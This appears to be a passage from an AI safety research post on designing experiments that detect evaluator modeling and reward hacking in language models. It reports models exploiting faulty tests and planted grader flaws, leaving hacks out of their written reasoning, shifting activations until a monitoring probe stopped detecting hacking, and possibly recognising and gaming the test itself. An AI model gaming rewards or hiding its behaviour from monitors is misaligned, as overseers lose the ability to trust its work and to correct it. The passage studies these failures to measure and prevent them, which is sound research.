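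They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, where the model learned to hack. Earlier work had found that models which learn to hack can become misaligned in unrelated situations, and that telling them in the prompt that hacking is acceptable prevents this. The implanted belief did not prevent it. On a combined measure of misalignment, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while hacking runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner than runs without them. The documents had changed the model, but its answers about the belief did not predict how later training would affect it.

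In another experiment by Jose and Stastny, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did steer the model as intended. They conclude that documents can reliably create new associations but that old ones are hard to override. This favors using arbitrary features such as A and C, for which a policy has no earlier associations.

The best control for planted knowledge of the grader is to train some policies with only neutral documents and introduce beliefs about the grader afterward. If Δ is larger after reinforcement learning than before it, the training made these policies more responsive to such beliefs, and planted knowledge cannot have caused the increase. Researchers still have to plant the beliefs to measure Δ, and no control in this design shows how often policies form accurate beliefs about their graders on their own.

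### What would a null result mean?

A policy may ignore a described flaw because it cannot exploit it, because it chooses not to, or because the optimization was too weak. Researchers can test the first explanation by asking the policy to produce the feature that the flaw rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this with the features they had planted in their judge's preferences. When asked, Qwen3-4B produced a required format in only 66% of trials but included blessing phrases in nearly 99%. Yet training on an instruction-following task never led it to exploit the judge's preference for blessings.

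Willingness is harder to establish. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test set with 26 kinds of exploit. After finetuning on half of them, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The models seemed about equally able to find the exploits but differed in how often they used them unprompted.

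A policy that refuses to cheat may still model its grader. A suitable control adds a harmless grader preference to the documents, such as for one coding style over another, that the policy can satisfy while still solving the problem. A policy that follows the style preference but avoids A is modeling its evaluator without reward hacking. If it also ignores the style preference, the prediction test can still show whether it represents the grader, but not why it doesn't act on that representation.

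Optimization may also transmit only a small part of a reward model's flaw to the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a reward model preferred planted responses by about 0.5 on two datasets, but only 17–23% of this preference appeared in the policy trained against it. The policy finetuned to use A without any belief about the grader controls for this. If reinforcement learning doesn't increase A even in that policy, the informed policy's failure to exploit A is little evidence about evaluator modeling.

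Researchers should also confirm that the whole procedure can detect evaluator modeling when it is present. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward-model errors it had read about. If Δ is near zero even for that model, the documents or the measurements need repair. Reddy M and Karmakar had to discard one of their own tests after a similar check showed that a model instructed to write subtly wrong programs had written mostly correct ones.

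### Could the policy recognize the test?

A capable policy may notice that it is odd to have learned from documents about an obscure coding standard. It may then ignore them, which would make Δ zero, or behave as it predicts the researchers want, which could make Δ large for the wrong reason.

Researchers can look for doubts in the policy's written reasoning, but that reasoning can omit much of what matters. The Llama and Gemma models that Hu and colleagues trained on documents almost never mentioned the hack in their reasoning, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Probing the policy's activations might work better, if researchers keep the results out of the reward. When Wong and colleagues penalized a policy for setting off a probe, the policy's activations shifted until the probe no longer detected the hacking.

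Varying how conspicuous the documents are would show whether Δ depends on how strange they seem. But a policy that recognized every version would respond to all of them the same way, and no control in this design rules out this possibility.
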